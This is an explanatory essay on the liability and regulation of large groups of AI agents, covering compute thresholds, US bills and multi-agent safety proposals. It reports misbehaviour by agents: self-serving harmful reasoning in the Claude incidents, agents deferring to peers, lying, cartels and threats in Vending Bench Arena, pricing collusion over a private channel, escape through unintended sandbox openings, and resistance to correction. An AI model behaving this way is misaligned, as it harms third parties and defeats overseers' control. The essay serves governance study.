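An attack involving 700 agents may not trace back to a single decision. Some of OpenAI's agents reasoned that they should continue because their peers were already doing it. Srinivasan and colleagues appointed a safety lead, which put one agent in charge of the whole result. But an agent can't pay damages or lose a licence, so responsibility has to rest with the people and companies involved, and several of them may have contributed.

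In the Claude incidents, an outside partner built the test environments and mistakenly connected them to the internet, while the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the first incidents both to a failure of operational security and to the models, which reasoned in self-serving ways and were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI thinks that training agents to work under an orchestrator made them more inclined to defer to other agents.

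If the developer is liable by rule, courts don't have to identify which agent made a decision. But the rule may make the wrong party pay. The customer often chooses how many agents to run, what tools they have and which agents can communicate with each other, and a group may combine models from several developers. If two companies' pricing agents settle on the same high price, each developer can point out that its own agent only followed the market. Dividing liability according to how much each party controlled would be fairer, but courts would need logs detailed enough to show who set up each part of the system.

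### What the law counts

Existing rules on advanced AI mostly use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under the EU AI Act (2024), developers have extra duties if their model poses "systemic risk", and any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to do so unless the developer shows otherwise. The count includes preparatory work, such as generating artificial training data, but excludes the computing power that customers use to run the model.

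The European Commission can also put a model below the threshold into this class. It can consider how autonomous the model is, how well it scales and what tools it can use, among other things, so it could take groups into account. But the duties still apply to the model, and they don't increase when a developer runs 10,000 copies. The Act also has rules for AI systems, which could cover a group of agents as a whole, but how strict they are depends mainly on the system's purpose.

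California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and reserves its strictest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those developers must also report their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These reports could cover large groups of agents that are used only inside the company, if the developer assesses them.

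Training compute has become a weak guide to the capabilities of even a single model. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in the company's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Such models fall below California's threshold but may still exceed the European one.

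Congress has passed none of the three main federal AI proposals, which Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. A discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

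These provisions apply to models and their developers, regardless of how many copies run or how much computing power they use. A rule that takes effect at release would also come too late for some of the largest groups, such as OpenAI's 10,000 agents, which ran on an unreleased model. The SAFE AI Act is the best suited of the three to groups because evaluators inside the company could have observed that run.

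Counting the computation used to run agents toward the existing thresholds would not solve the problem. A model performs roughly two operations per active parameter for each token it processes. If OpenAI's model had 500 billion active parameters (an invented figure), writing 130 billion tokens would take about 1.3 × 10^23 operations, around a thousandth of California's threshold. Even if the agents had also read 100 tokens for every token they wrote, the total would be about an eighth of the threshold. A threshold for groups of agents would have to be separate and much lower.

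A developer could stay below a limit of 1,000 agents by running two groups of 600 and passing results between them. The limit would also cover 1,000 customer-service agents that never communicate, but miss the 45 agents that found 266 software flaws. A better trigger for regulation might consider the total number of tokens, whether the agents share their work, and whether they can act outside a sandbox, but regulators would need to see the developer's records to apply it.

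### Proposals made for groups

Some researchers want to regulate the environment in which agents meet. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest that artificial general intelligence (AGI) may appear first in a group of agents that have complementary skills but are not generally intelligent individually. They call this the patchwork AGI hypothesis. To prepare for it, they propose "sandbox economies", in which agents trade services under market rules. The operators would keep records for audits, track each agent's reputation and oversee the whole system.

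An important design choice is how easily money, information and actions can cross the boundary between the sandbox and the human economy. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) calls this permeability and expects it to differ between sectors. For example, agents might have to prove themselves in a sealed sandbox before doing high-risk work but not low-risk work. Sealing the sandbox makes it safer but limits the useful work its agents can do. The more openings it has, the closer it comes to letting agents join the existing economy. The Hugging Face incident shows that agents can also find openings that the operators did not intend.

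Reputation would help agents that are poor at judging others. Anthropic tested this ability by giving an agent reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The agent had to choose routes and was not told that any scout was unreliable, but it could compare overlapping reports. At higher rates of lying, the accuracy of Mythos 5 stayed near 85%, while that of the Sonnet models fell to 62%. A public record of past lies would have shown them which scout to distrust. But Anthropic notes that an operator can copy or repurpose an agent at will, so an agent with a bad record could return as a fresh copy unless the record is tied to the agent's owner. That requires a reliable way to identify the owner.

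Markets can also encourage the behaviour that oversight is meant to prevent. In Vending Bench Arena, Claude agents lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals. Anthropic traced this to training for business tasks and for resisting hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8. Market rules alone would therefore not be enough, because the same rules can produce different results when agents are trained differently.

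Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, put more weight on research and testing. They distinguish three kinds of failure: miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal fail to work together; conflict between agents with different goals; and collusion, in which agents cooperate when they shouldn't. They call for testing groups of agents for dangerous capabilities, running open-ended simulations and developing secure protocols for communication between agents. These measures require less of companies than a new kind of economy would, and they can begin sooner. But large tests are expensive, and the results may not carry over to agents that meet in the real world with different owners and instructions.

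A remedy for one of these failures can make another worse. A private channel helps agents avoid duplicate work, but it also helped Anthropic's pricing agents collude. Anderson sees a similar trade-off in training. Agents that hold firmly to their own task are harder for a swarm to recruit, but they may also be harder for a human to correct and quicker to fight other agents over a shared resource. A developer that trains against collusion would therefore also have to test for conflict and resistance to correction.
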